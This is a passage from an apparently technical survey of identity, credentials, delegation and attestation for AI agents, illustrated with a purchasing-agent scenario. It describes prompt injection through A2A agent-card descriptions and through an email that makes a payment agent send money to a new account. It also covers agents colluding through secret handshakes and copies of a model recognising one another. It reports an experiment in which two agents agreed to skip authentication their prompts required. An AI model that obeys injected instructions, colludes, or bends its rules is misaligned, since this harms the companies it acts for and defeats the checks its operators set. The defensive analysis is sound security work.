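Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a similar arrangement for API keys. The agent names the service it wants to reach, such as GitHub, and a trusted component adds the key to the request after it has left the agent's environment. The team looked for the key in 20 environment variables and 12 common file locations, and sent requests to three websites that return whatever they receive, to check whether the key was sent to the wrong destination.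 All 16 of their checks gave the expected result, including one confirming that the agent could still log in to GitHub. The test was small and used their own company's product, and they describe it as a functional evaluation, not a certification.

Rahman and Kim instead split a GPT-4o agent in two, so that the part reading the web page had no access to the token. None of their attacks then succeeded, and the agent could still do 90% of its ordinary work.

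An attacker who hijacks an agent can still use it to get a tag on a false bank account number. Kenney and colleagues accept this limit, and they rate moving the key out of reach as barely reducing the danger from an agent with too many permissions. But the attacker can get tags only while he controls the agent, whereas a stolen key works until somebody replaces it. The service can also refuse requests for new bank details from a sales agent.

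A signing service can partly fix the weakness of a group key. If it lets each instance make tags only under its own name, and checks other members' tags without revealing K, then instance 18 can no longer pose as instance 17. The members still have to trust the service, because whoever runs it can forge any tag.

### Secrets that others can guess

A secret can also be weak from the start. Programs often come with a default key that works until the operator sets another, and anyone who has read the published code knows it. *Vibe Password Generation*, a February 2026 study by the security firm Irregular, shows coding agents producing such defaults. One agent wrote a web service with a random-looking API key that the service would accept if the operator forgot to choose another. If the operator publishes that code, a caller who presents the key proves only that it could read the code.

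Keys that a model makes up are often weak too. Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations and got only 30 different ones. One 16-character password, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, came up 18 times. Irregular used the frequency of characters at each position to estimate the strength of these passwords at about 27 bits, compared with 98 bits for random ones of the same length.

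This matters for challenge-response because a thief who has recorded one nonce and its tag can test guesses on his own computer. He computes the tag under each candidate secret and compares it with the recorded one, so the supplier never sees a failed attempt. Testing 2²⁷ candidates at a million guesses a second takes a little over two minutes, while testing 2⁹⁸ would take about 10 million billion years. His first guess would succeed 36% of the time against a password chosen like those in Irregular's sample.

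The same problem affects any question an agent answers from its training. If the purchasing agent asks an obscure question about the history of cardboard, every copy of the model can answer it, including the thief's. A secret has to come from a source that outsiders' copies cannot access, such as the operating system's random number generator. The terms of a past deal are a weaker choice, because they may be in an invoice that many people have seen.

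### Secret handshakes

Members of some groups don't want outsiders to know that they belong. If one agent shows a signed membership card first and the other turns out to be an outsider, the outsider has learned the secret. Balfanz and colleagues solved this with a secret handshake, in which each side learns of the other's membership only if both belong to the same group.

The group's administrator picks a master secret and gives each member a pseudonym and a secret value computed from the two. The method relies on a pairing, a function that combines two values so that multiplying either one by a number has the same effect on the result. A toy example of a pairing is 2 raised to the product of the two values. If the master secret is 5, members with the pseudonyms 2 and 3 get the secret values 10 and 15. The first member combines its 10 with the other's pseudonym, 3, and gets 2³⁰. The second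 combines its 15 with the first's pseudonym, 2, and also gets 2³⁰. An outsider with the pseudonym 3 and the secret value 21, from a group whose master secret is 7, gets 2⁴², which doesn't match the first member's result. In the toy version, anyone could recover the master secret by dividing 10 by 2. The real scheme uses points on an elliptic curve, where such division is believed to be infeasible.

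The handshake takes three messages:

1. The first agent sends its pseudonym and a nonce.
2. The second agent sends its own pseudonym and nonce, with a hash of the common value, both pseudonyms, both nonces and the digit 0.
3. The first agent sends the same kind of hash with the digit 1.

The nonces and digits prevent replay and reflection. An observer can see that two parties have tried a handshake, but can't tell whether it succeeded or which group they belong to. The first agent can stop after the second message, when it knows that the other is a member but hasn't yet proved its own membership. This gives it a small advantage, but only a fellow member can do it.

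A shared group key could hide membership from outsiders too, but any member could then impersonate any other. In the handshake scheme, members can't impersonate one another even if they pool their secrets. The administrator knows which pseudonyms belong to whom, so it can trace a compromised member from a record of the exchange and revoke that member's pseudonyms without changing everyone else's keys. Members need a supply of pseudonyms to keep observers from linking their handshakes. Neither party can prove the other's membership to an outsider.

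Some groups may not want an administrator with this much power. In *Private Handshakes* (2008), Hoepman designed a version in which the administrator cannot trace members. Manulis, Poettering and Tsudik pointed out in 2010 that handshake schemes of the time also trusted the administrator not to issue credentials to members who don't exist, and a real member would have no way to tell if it did.

None of this depends on what the group is for. Balfanz and colleagues' examples include air marshals and a pro-democracy movement under an oppressive government. The food company could use a handshake so that its fraud investigators' agents could find one another without alerting a dishonest employee. Three carton makers could use the same protocol so that their sales agents could recognise one another during the food company's tender and agree on a high price. The messages would look alike and the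 proof of membership would be equally sound, so two agents that share a secret may be working together honestly or colluding.

### Do copies of one model already share a secret?

Two instances of the same model may share a secret without anyone giving them one. Of the 1,225 possible pairs among Irregular's 50 passwords, 156 (12.7%) match. So two fresh instances of Claude Opus 4.6, asked separately, would produce the same password about one time in eight. Random passwords of that length would practically never match. The same tendency would give two instances a fair chance of agreeing on the name of a meeting place or a password for a shared file without exchanging a message.

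The habits could also help an instance recognise a copy of itself. Irregular found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each had their own patterns, and suggested that such patterns could reveal which model wrote a piece of code. An instance that asks an unknown agent for a password and gets `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` has good reason to suspect that Claude wrote it.

This kind of recognition works as long as nobody is trying to deceive. Authentication has to work against an impostor, who can also ask Claude for a password. Asking a new question in each conversation doesn't help, because the impostor can pass it to the model and return the answer. A matching answer shows at most that the stranger has access to the model, as millions of people do. It doesn't show who the stranger's operator is, and a genuine copy will often give a different answer. Fairoze and colleagues similarly note that, in their attack,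 a decoder trained once through a model's public interface can be used against all of that model's users.

An unreleased model comes closer to having a real shared secret, since only its developer's staff and systems can query it. Even then, its habits would work like a group key held by every instance. Each published answer would leak a little of the key, and nobody could replace it without changing the model.

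## Credentials: tying a key to a name, an owner and a permission

The purchasing agent learns almost nothing about a new supplier from a valid signature, because a thief can generate a key pair in less than a second. To learn more, it can use a credential, which is a statement, signed by an issuer, that ties the supplier's public key to a name, an owner or a permission. The purchasing agent then depends on how well the issuer checked the supplier.

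### The life of one credential

Suppose the supplier's head office issues credentials to its own agents, and the food company received the head office's public key when the two companies signed their contract. Sales agent 17 gets its credential in four steps:

1. The agent's key program generates a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. It sends the public key to head office and signs a nonce to show that it holds the private key.
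3. Head office checks its records to confirm that the request comes from one of its sales agents.
4. Head office signs a statement that contains the public key, the name "sales agent 17", the owner, a serial number, an expiry date and a permission to quote prices.

When the agent contacts the buyer, it sends the credential with a signed answer to the purchasing agent's nonce. The credential doesn't have to be secret, because a thief who copies it still can't answer the nonce. Many online services instead use bearer tokens, such as API keys, which require no signed answer.

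The purchasing agent verifies head office's signature on the credential, then uses the public key inside it to verify the answer to the nonce. It checks the expiry date and whether head office has withdrawn the serial number. Then it compares the request with the permission in the credential. It rejects the message about the new bank account at this step, because the credential covers only price quotes.

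*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes three attacks that such checks have to stop. An attacker can alter an ID on its way to the verifier, invent one and name someone else as its author, or use a genuine ID for the wrong instance. The issuer's signature stops the first two. The third is harder to stop when instances share a private key. Chan and colleagues add that the verifier must also trust the ID's author, which no signature can guarantee.

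If a thief copies the agent's private key, head office can add the credential's serial number to a public list of withdrawn ones. This helps only if verifiers read the list. A purchasing agent that downloads it every morning could accept the stolen key for up to 24 hours. Head office could instead issue credentials that expire after an hour, though 1,200 agents would then need 28,800 renewals a day.

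An agent that makes ten payments a second could make 36,000 before a one-hour credential expires. South therefore suggests limiting how often an agent can use a credential. A limit of five payments caps the loss at five if one service does the counting, but two banks that don't share a counter would each accept five. South also warns that withdrawing a credential may leave the agent's registration and trust relationships in place, so a company that discovers a compromised agent has to remove those as well.

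### Certificates, DIDs and verifiable credentials

Two companies with no contract between them need an issuer that both already recognise. On the web, certificate authorities fill that role. An authority checks that the applicant controls a domain, such as cartons.example, and then signs a certificate that ties the domain to a public key. The authority's main key usually signs a certificate for a second key, which signs the supplier's certificate. The purchasing agent follows this chain of signatures up to a key that came with its operating system.

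A web certificate identifies a domain, so all forty instances behind cartons.example look the same. A thief can also get a valid certificate for a domain he owns, such as carton-s.example.

Inside a company, a system called SPIFFE checks each running program and its machine, then gives the program its own short-lived certificate. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed ten standards and guidelines for agent identity and rated only the SPIFFE family as ready for production, noting that it covers identity but not authorisation. According to South, SPIFFE depends on knowing and controlling the machines, so it doesn't extend naturally to a buyer that cannot see the supplier's infrastructure.

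An agent can create a decentralised identifier (DID) itself, without an authority. It then publishes a DID document that lists its public keys, often on a ledger that many organisations run together. If the agent changes its key, it updates the document and keeps its identifier.

In *Self-Certifying Identity and Capability-Based Delegation for Autonomous AI Agents*, Duda, Korczynski and colleagues (2026) compute an agent's identifier from its public key. They run the key through two hash functions and write the 160-bit result as 32 letters and digits. Anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that a key matches an identifier, but the identifier doesn't show whose agent it is. Duda and colleagues therefore combine these identifiers with domain names, which people recognise.

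A verifiable credential supplements a DID with a signed claim about its holder. The holder adds its own signature when presenting the credential. It works much like a certificate, but anyone can issue one and it can contain any claim. The supplier's bank, for example, could sign a credential stating that account 1111 belongs to the supplier. If the purchasing agent demanded such a credential for every new account, a thief would have to deceive or corrupt a bank to redirect the 4,100 euros.

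### What a signed agent card vouches for

In Google's A2A protocol, an agent introduces itself with an agent card, a short file at a standard web address. It lists the agent's name, skills, network address and login requirements. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide from the foundation that now governs the protocol, describes two ways to abuse a card. In shadowing, an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the network address, so work goes to the attacker instead. In context poisoning, the attacker uses the card's descriptions for prompt injection.

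Since July 2025, a card can include a signature. The signer puts the card into a standard form, with fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces, so that the same content always gives the same string of characters. It then signs that string, which protects the network address against later changes.

A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key approved exactly this text. It doesn't show that the skills are real, that the descriptions are free of hidden instructions, or who owns the key. Ghumare separates verifying the signature from deciding whether to trust the organisation behind the key. The card can include the download address of the key that checks it, so a thief can sign his own card and give the address of his own key. The purchasing agent should accept only keys from an address it already associates with the supplier.

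A card also doesn't show who sent a particular message. The supplier's card is public, so anyone can mention it in an email about a new bank account. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* leaves identity to ordinary web security. The receiving agent must authenticate every request, and the sending agent must get its credentials outside A2A.

Agent Community's *PKA Endpoint Proof* publishes an agent's key through the domain name system. Agent Community states clearly that the method proves a network address controls a key, but does not authenticate a user or authorise an action.

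### Passing authority down a chain

Agents often hand parts of a job to other agents, which need some of the original permission. In the example below, a purchasing manager starts a chain of delegation that ends with an agent contacting a bank.

| Link | From and to | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager to purchasing agent | Spend up to 5,000 euros on packaging before Friday |
| 2 | Purchasing agent to payment agent | Pay the supplier up to 4,100 euros today |
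| 3 | Payment agent to transfer agent | Pay the supplier a first instalment of up to 2,000 euros within the hour |

Each link is a signed statement that names the key of the next agent. The bank already knows the manager's key. It checks that the right key signed each link, that no permission exceeds the one above it, and that the transfer agent can answer a fresh nonce. If the payment agent writes 6,000 euros into link 3, the signature on that link is valid, but the bank refuses because link 2 allows only 4,100.

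The rule that each link may only narrow the permission doesn't limit total spending. The purchasing agent could permit three payment agents to spend 4,100 euros each. Each permission is below the manager's limit of 5,000 euros, but together they allow 12,300. To enforce the limit, the bank has to keep a running total of all payments authorized under link 1.

South describes two ways to build such chains. In the centralised version, an agent asks a server for a narrower token each time it delegates. The server can track the total and cancel permissions, but every delegation has to wait for it. In the other version, the holder of a token can narrow it without contacting anyone. One such design, the macaroon, can use the HMAC function from earlier sections. The bank holds a secret K and gives the purchasing agent the tag T1 = HMAC(K, "up to 5,000 euros"). The purchasing agent computes T2 = HMAC(T1,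 "up to 4,100 euros") and passes T2 and both texts to the payment agent. The payment agent can narrow the permission again by using T2 as the next key, but it can't work backwards to T1, so it can't remove the 4,100-euro limit. The bank checks the final tag by recomputing the chain from K.

These offline tokens are hard to revoke, a problem South calls largely unsolved. If the manager withdraws the purchasing agent's permission on Wednesday, nobody has a list of the tokens that other agents have already derived from it. One proposed standard, the Shared Signals Framework, would notify the services concerned of such events. A bank that gets the notice can reject every chain that begins with the cancelled link, but a seller that doesn't get it will continue to accept those chains.

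### Authority used for the wrong task

A chain can be valid and still authorise something nobody intended. Link 2 lets the payment agent pay the supplier 4,100 euros today, but it doesn't specify an order or an account. The agent pays for the cartons in the morning. In the afternoon it reads an email with a hidden instruction to pay the supplier another 4,100 euros into a new account, and it presents the same chain again. The signatures are valid, the amount is within the limit, and the agent answers the bank's nonce correctly because it is the payment agent.

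To prevent this, the permission has to specify its task. If link 2 specified "order 731, account 1111, one payment", and the bank recorded each permission it had used, the bank would have two reasons to refuse the afternoon payment. The A2A rules are similar. An agent that needs further authority can pause a task until someone grants it. Ghumare explains that the pause itself grants no authority, and that nobody may assume a credential obtained during one pause covers later messages, even in the same task.

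A precise permission doesn't help if the thief deceives the purchasing agent before it writes link 2, because the agent will then write the thief's account number into the link. To prevent this, the manager would have to approve the account herself. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which South describes, allows this. The user signs a general instruction and later signs the specific purchase. For tasks approved in advance, the agent can sign the purchase itself if it exactly meets the conditions in the general instruction. The protection then depends on how precise those conditions are.

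Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when somebody tricks it into using its own authority for them. The email's author has no right to move the food company's money, but the payment agent does.

### An experiment with two domains and four agents

In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025) tested whether language-model agents can carry out these checks themselves. They set up two security domains, each representing an organisation with two agents. One domain ran on the agent framework LangChain and the other on AutoGen. Every agent had a DID, and its DID document was on a public test ledger run by the Canadian province of British Columbia.

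In each domain, one agent issued credentials and the other requested them. The requesting agent started with a basic credential, which identified it as little more than an agent of its domain. It used this to authenticate itself to the issuing agent, which authenticated itself in return. The issuing agent then gave it a richer credential for use outside the domain. Agents from the two domains exchanged their richer credentials over A2A. The basic ones would have been useless there, because the other domain couldn't look up the key used to sign them.

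Ordinary software tools did the cryptography, but the language models ran the procedure. A system prompt described the steps in plain language, and the model decided when to call a tool, what to pass to it and when to move to the next step. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues chose this design partly because a model can judge claims written in free text. They also wanted agents to adapt the procedure when appropriate, for example by authenticating in only one direction.

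The team tested several OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the mini version of each. Each model ran the procedure 100 times inside each domain and the exchange between domains 10 times. With GPT-4.1, nearly all runs succeeded in the AutoGen domain and between domains, but few did in the LangChain domain, although the prompts were almost the same. The success between domains is weak evidence, because a procedure that fails 10% of the time would still succeed in all ten runs 35% of the time.

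Agents lost track of data they had already received and requested it again. Some waited indefinitely after authenticating each other, or disagreed about which step they had reached. In several runs a model misspelled or dropped part of a credential while passing it on, which made the signature invalid. Other failures came from the software, which couldn't retrieve a definition that some credentials referred to.

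These failures were inconvenient but safe, because the agents rejected genuine partners. In one run the failure was dangerous. One agent failed to authenticate while the other was about to issue a credential, and the two agreed that one-way authentication was enough, although their system prompts required it in both directions. The designers wanted the models to be flexible, but here the models used that flexibility where the rules forbade it.

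The experiment had no attacker, so one such case in at least 800 runs probably understates the risk. An impostor would propose skipping the check every time and could try different arguments until one worked. One success would be enough, because a credential issued by mistake passes later checks in other domains as easily as a genuine one.

Fixed code removes this weakness because it can block the step "issue credential" until both checks have succeeded, whatever the agents say to each other. It also copies credentials without misspelling them. It would save most of the time too, since nearly all of it was spent waiting for the models, while looking up keys and running the tools took less than 1%.

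Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to move credential handling into fixed code, while still letting the model start conversations, decide which credentials to share and interpret claims. They warn that their results depend heavily on this one implementation and don't prove that a language model can never run such a procedure. Newer models would probably complete more runs. But the argument for fixed code doesn't depend on how often a model makes mistakes, because even a very capable model reads the impostor's arguments and fixed code doesn't.

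The model's remaining role carries some risk because a free-text claim can contain hidden instructions. A cautious design would let the model refuse permission based on its reading of a claim, but never grant permission that the code would deny.

### Who should issue identities?

The operator is the obvious issuer of credentials because it knows which agents it runs. Chan and colleagues explore a system in which the companies that run AI systems for users attach IDs to individual instances. Duda and colleagues make the agents' providers the main source of trust, since agents may be too short-lived to build a reputation. But an operator has an interest in what it certifies, and a dishonest one can sign a statement that its agents are honest.

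*A2A Trust*, a September 2026 proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, tries to separate the roles of agent owner and policy authority. Both must sign a document, and verifiers must refuse it if both signatures come from the same key. An owner who fills both roles can still pass this check by using two keys.

A registry is a more independent issuer if it checks what it signs. South describes what happened without such checks in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. MCP relied on a method that let any program register itself and receive an identifier, which produced many anonymous programs with no link to a developer or company that could answer for them. According to Ghumare, A2A has no standard registry, so each company has to build or buy its own directory.

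States already keep company registers, and the European Union's eIDAS regulation provides for lists of trusted issuers. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues think the regulation could be adapted to agents, although Otsuka and colleagues note that its digital wallets are designed for citizens. A state could tell the food company which business to sue, but it seems unlikely to register forty sales agents that exist for a morning.

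An agent can issue its own DID without anyone's permission, so no registry can exclude it or charge it a fee. A self-issued DID is enough for a purchasing agent that only needs to check whether it is dealing with the same party as last week. A payment requires more, because the DID doesn't identify anyone who can return the money, and a thief can create as many DIDs as he likes.

It would probably work best for public registers or certificate authorities to identify companies, and for companies to identify their agents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) suggests a naming system that fits this arrangement. Each agent has a global identifier that anyone can use, and its home organisation maps that identifier to a local one and confirms that the agent exists. South worries that each vendor will develop its own system, so that one agent will need dozens of identities.

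Chan and colleagues recommend IDs mainly where an agent can do serious harm, such as in financial transactions. They want services to stay open to agents without IDs. For example, a bank could limit how many requests an unidentified agent may make. The food company could accept price quotes from anyone and demand a credential before it pays. South fears the web could split into two tiers, with anonymous agents shut out of the better one.

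### The state of the standards

Much of the IETF's work on agent identity consists of drafts, which have no official approval and expire after six months unless renewed. Duda and colleagues' June 2026 proposal is a first version. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues reviewed a broader draft called AIMS, which combines existing standards into one design for agents, and found its security sections unfinished. Web Bot Auth, a proposal supported by companies such as Cloudflare, lets an agent sign its requests to websites, but South points out that the signature identifies the platform that runs the agent and doesn't grant access to private data.

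Most proposals for delegation extend OAuth, the standard that lets a person allow one app to use her account with another. Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth handles a single delegation well but longer chains poorly. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes standard fields for an agent's identity, its chain of delegation and attestation of its software. South favours tokens that name both the user and the agent acting for her, so that a bank's log would show the payment agent as well as the manager.

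NIST's February concept paper drew more than 600 responses, which the agency used to develop ten design principles published in October 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles call for every agent to have its own identity, separate from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it, and for its access to be minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST also wants to keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try, which supports the case for enforcing permissions with fixed code. To stop a confused deputy, it recommends combining delegation, minimal permissions, separate policies and deterministic access decisions. The principles cover consumers' agents as well as those inside companies. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten, and it plans demonstrations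 and a practice guide.

### The privacy objection and selective disclosure

An identity that makes an agent accountable also makes it traceable. Suppose the purchasing agent shows the same credential to three carton makers when it asks for quotes. If the makers compare their records, they can see that it approached all three, how often it asked and how urgently it needs cartons. South warns that such records can form detailed profiles of the people behind the agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that IDs could help attackers target particular agents and their users.

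One reply is selective disclosure, which lets an agent reveal only the parts of a credential that the other side needs. Nandakumar and Jennings (2026), in *SD Agent*, apply it to A2A agent cards:

1. A registry combines each claim with its own random value, called a salt, and computes the hash.
2. It signs a card that contains the hashes in place of the claims.
3. The agent presents the card, together with the text and salt of the claims it wants to reveal, and proves that it holds the key named in the card.
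4. The verifier computes the hashes of those claims and checks that they appear in the signed card.

The salt prevents guessing. Without it, a carton maker could hash "may spend up to 5,000 euros", then 6,000 and so on, until a result matched a hash in the card.

This hides the card's contents, but it doesn't stop the three carton makers from recognising the same agent. Nandakumar and Jennings intend presentations to different verifiers to be unlinkable, and they allow a registry to issue several cards to one agent for different purposes. But their draft also requires all of an agent's cards to carry the same identifier, which is always visible, so the carton makers can recognise the agent just by comparing identifiers.

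Anonymous credentials go further. Using a zero-knowledge proof, the purchasing agent could prove that a trusted issuer has authorised it to buy packaging, without showing the credential or any lasting identifier. South considers this promising but says it is still very hard to fit into existing identity standards and regulations. The supplier also needs a way to identify an anonymous buyer that never pays for its cartons. Chan and colleagues suggest that in some cases only government authorities should be able to see a user's identity, but acknowledge that whoever obtains it could pass it on, deliberately or by accident.

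## Proving which program and which model is running

A credential can tie a key to the supplier, but the key still works if a thief replaces the program that uses it or a hidden line in an email redirects the agent. To detect a replaced program, the purchasing agent needs evidence about the software using the key. That evidence can come from the processor, a mathematical proof, a separate service that records the agent's actions, or the model's own answers.

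### Hardware attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the administrator. When a program starts there, the hardware computes a hash of its code, called a measurement. Attestation is a signed statement of that measurement. The supplier's agent could use it like this:

1. The supplier loads the agent's program into the TEE, and the hardware measures it.
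2. The program generates a key pair inside the TEE and never lets the private key out.
3. The purchasing agent sends a nonce.
4. The program requests an attestation document that covers the measurement, the nonce and the new public key. The hardware signs it with a key whose certificates lead back to the chip manufacturer or the cloud provider.
5. The purchasing agent checks the signatures and the nonce, and compares the measurement with the one it expects.
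6. The program signs its later messages with the private key from step 2.

Without the new key, an attacker could pass the nonce to a genuine agent elsewhere and present that agent's attestation as their own. The key also identifies the instance, because it exists only inside that run.

The purchasing agent has to know which measurement to expect. If the program is open source and always compiles to the same file, the food company can compute the hash itself. Otherwise it needs an auditor or someone else it trusts to publish the right value. Every update changes the hash, even one that corrects a single character.

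In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested attestation with agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. They wanted to let a developer prove, without revealing an agent's prompt, that the agent's replies had passed through a particular guardrail, a program that checks for unsafe or false content. They ran the guardrail in Amazon's version of a TEE and loaded the private agent after the hardware had taken its measurement. Each attestation document contains a hash of the user's message and the reply, so the user can confirm that the measured program gave this reply to this message.

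The team altered a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a byte of the document 100 times and the reply 100 times, and verification caught every change. These tests show the software compares its hashes and signatures correctly, but nobody tried to break into the TEE. Producing a document took 98 milliseconds and checking it took 5. Running the guardrail and the agent inside the TEE made them 25% to 38% slower. Renting the computer cost 18.5 times as much as renting a small ordinary one, mainly because the whole system has to fit in protected memory.

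The measurement doesn't cover the agent, which arrives later, or the model, GPT-5.1, which ran on an outside service. A developer could therefore give the agent a fraudulent prompt and still produce valid documents. The guardrail also makes mistakes. Llama Guard 3, one of the two in the experiment, caught only 54% of the unsafe content. Its code is public, so a malicious developer can look for wording that gets past it. Jin and colleagues describe a financial news agent that presents a valid proof and still misleads its users, and warn developers not to advertise the method as proof of safety.

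### Attesting the model's weights

To prove which model is running as well, the supplier has to run the model's weights on protected hardware. On recent servers, an Intel processor can isolate a whole virtual machine, and NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protection to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. The verifier receives a signed measurement of the virtual machine and a separate report from the GPU. The measured software can hash the weights file before loading it and stop if the hash differs from a value written into its code. This identifies the exact weights, not just a model name. If the model is closed, only its developer can say which hash is right.

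*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares models running on the same machine with confidential computing on and off. A well-configured system lost 1% to 3% of its throughput, while standard software lost 30% to 40%. Much of the difference came from the number of commands sent to the GPU, because encryption added about 12 microseconds to each. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, confidential computing made each step take 2.41 times as long, but only 1.04 times as long when the software combined the commands into one.

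Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, but the overhead also appears modest in other work. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports an overhead of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. None of these figures includes the attestation itself. In *EnclaveX* (2026), attesting a virtual machine with an NVIDIA H200 GPU took about 1.18 seconds. That delay would be acceptable once per negotiation, but probably not for every message.

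A more serious problem is that the purchasing agent wants proof about a machine that may belong to the supplier it is checking. A cloud customer, by contrast, uses a TEE to keep its data from the cloud company. According to the survey, TEEs are designed to resist software attacks, and the trend has been to trade resistance to physical attack for speed. A supplier that extracted the attestation key from its own chip could sign any measurement it liked. Attestation from a large cloud company's data centre is therefore more convincing than attestation from the supplier's back office, provided the food company trusts the cloud company. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) concludes that ordinary remote attestation fails when the owner may have modified both the host computer and the GPU's built-in software.

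### AgentDID: questions about the agent's current state

A measurement describes the program as it started, so it doesn't show whether the agent still has the price it negotiated an hour ago or whether its tools work. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds checks for these. After the agent authenticates with a decentralised identifier, credentials and a signed nonce, the verifier gives it two further challenges.

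The first is a readiness probe, a small task with a deadline. In one example, the verifier supplies a new text each time, and the agent has to summarise it, look up the date with one tool and compute the text's SHA-256 hash with another. The verifier checks that the hash matches exactly and has a language model judge whether the written reply agrees with the tools' results.

In the second challenge, each side computes a hash of its own record of the conversation so far, the agent signs its hash, and the verifier compares the two. If the supplier's system has handed the negotiation to an instance without the history, the hashes differ. This would keep the purchasing agent from discussing payment with an instance that has no record of the 4,100-euro price.

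Both challenges detect faults better than fraud. The agent's own software computes the hash, so a thief with a copy of the conversation can compute the same one. Comparing hashes also covers only what both sides have seen, so it misses a malicious email that the supplier's agent has read in the meantime. An impostor can pass the readiness probe by forwarding it to a capable agent. Xu and colleagues offer a proof that nobody can feasibly forge an agent's state, but they define readiness by outwardly observable behaviour, so an impostor with a capable helper counts as ready.

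The verifier has to trust the issuers of the credentials and the blockchain that stores the identifiers. Registering an agent took about 15 seconds and would have cost about 88 cents. A complete check took about 13.5 seconds. Authentication took 6.5 of those seconds, mostly waiting for the blockchain, and the readiness probe took about as long because it had to wait for the language model. The context check took less than a second.

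Throughput rose from 0.07 checks a second with one pair of agents to 3.25 with 50 pairs because the pairs ran side by side, though each pair still waited about as long. At 13.5 seconds per check, 50 pairs would ideally complete 3.7 checks a second, so the system fell about 12% short. The largest test involved 100 agents and no attackers, which is limited evidence for a system its designers want to scale to millions.

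### Binding Agent ID: the program as the identity

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the program part of the agent's identity. The agent's identifier is computed from its program file, configuration and name, and its user's identifier. The agent then uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) to prove that a program matching the identifier ran. This proof doesn't depend on a chip manufacturer.

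A zkVM runs a program and records every step. Suppose the program adds 2 to a secret number and multiplies the result by 3. If the secret is 5, the record is 5, 7, 21. The program determines two equations that the record must satisfy: the second number is the first plus 2, and the third is three times the second. The zkVM produces a proof that the equations hold, which the verifier can check without learning the secret. Different code leads to different equations, so a thief who has stolen the agent's key but runs another program can't produce a proof that matches the identifier.

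An agent needs a chain of such proofs. The first shows that the face of the person at the computer matches the owner's stored template, and the second shows that the agent's configuration matches a record on a blockchain. Each turn of the conversation then adds another proof. Every proof checks the one before it, so nobody can leave out a step or change the order. Lin and colleagues measured the overhead on a computer with an Apple M1 chip.

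| Step | Time to prove | Time to verify | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's face | 15 seconds | 14 milliseconds | 238 KB |
| Configuration | 31 seconds | 28 milliseconds | 488 KB |
| First turn | 40 seconds | 43 milliseconds | 737 KB |
| Second turn | 38 seconds | 74 milliseconds | 987 KB |
| Third turn | 38 seconds | 93 milliseconds | 1,236 KB |

Proving a three-turn conversation takes nearly three minutes, although the program itself runs for less than 20 milliseconds per step. The paper's appendix lists the final proof's size as a constant 150 to 250 KB, but in the paper's own measurements the proofs grew by about 250 KB per turn. At that rate, a 20-turn conversation would end with a proof of about 5.5 MB.

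The language model is too large for this method and runs on a remote server, so Lin and colleagues use a technique called zkTLS to prove which server sent the model's reply. This could show that a reply came from OpenAI's address, but not which weights OpenAI used. The paper doesn't report the overhead of zkTLS separately.

The zkVM proves that the right program processed its inputs correctly, but the inputs can still be false. Both ends of a TLS connection hold the same session keys, so an operator who controls the agent's machine could write the model's reply himself, encrypt it with those keys and feed it into the proof. To prevent this, a third party has to hold part of the key or watch the traffic, and the steps that Lin and colleagues describe include no third party. In the face check, the proof doesn't cover the camera or the software that turns a face into numbers, so whoever controls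 the machine could submit the stored template as the new picture and get a perfect match.

### Proof-Carrying Messages: evidence from a separate signer

A shop's payments agent may not need to know which program sent a refund request, as long as the facts in the request are true. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) builds a protocol called Proof-Carrying Messages around this idea. In its example, a customer-service agent asks the payments agent to refund $120 on order 81. The customer-service agent claims that Alice approved refunds of up to $200 for this order, that the refund software passed its tests, and that it fetched the order from the company's server. Authenticating the sender doesn't prove any of these claims, because the sender may be mistaken or hijacked.

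The protocol gives every key to a signer, a separate service that the agents can't control. The refund then takes four steps:

1. The customer-service agent submits its tool calls to the signer, which decides whether to allow them and records each one in a log. The agent cannot write to the log.
2. Alice gives her approval to the signer, which records that too.
3. The agent writes the refund request and attaches the log records that support its claims. The signer adds the time and a nonce, and signs the whole message.
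4. The payments agent checks the signature and the records, and classes each claim as proven, unproven or failed.

The log is a Merkle tree. The signer hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains, which it signs. To show that one record belongs to a log of a million, the agent needs to send only about 20 other hashes with it.

A claim counts as proven only if someone other than the agent recorded the event. If an agent runs software tests itself and reports that they passed, the claim stays unproven. In a demonstration, a payments agent accepted a $120 refund that Alice had approved. It marked the claim about the tests as unproven when no evidence came with it, and rejected a request for $500 because Alice's limit was $200.

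Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, of which 712 contained lies of 16 kinds. The protocol accepted 10 of the lies, or 1.4%. All 10 cited a real but outdated event, such as a test that passed before somebody changed the code. Two separately written verifiers agreed on every message. The typical check took about a millisecond, but an honest sender also had to wait about a second for the signed log to include its latest records.

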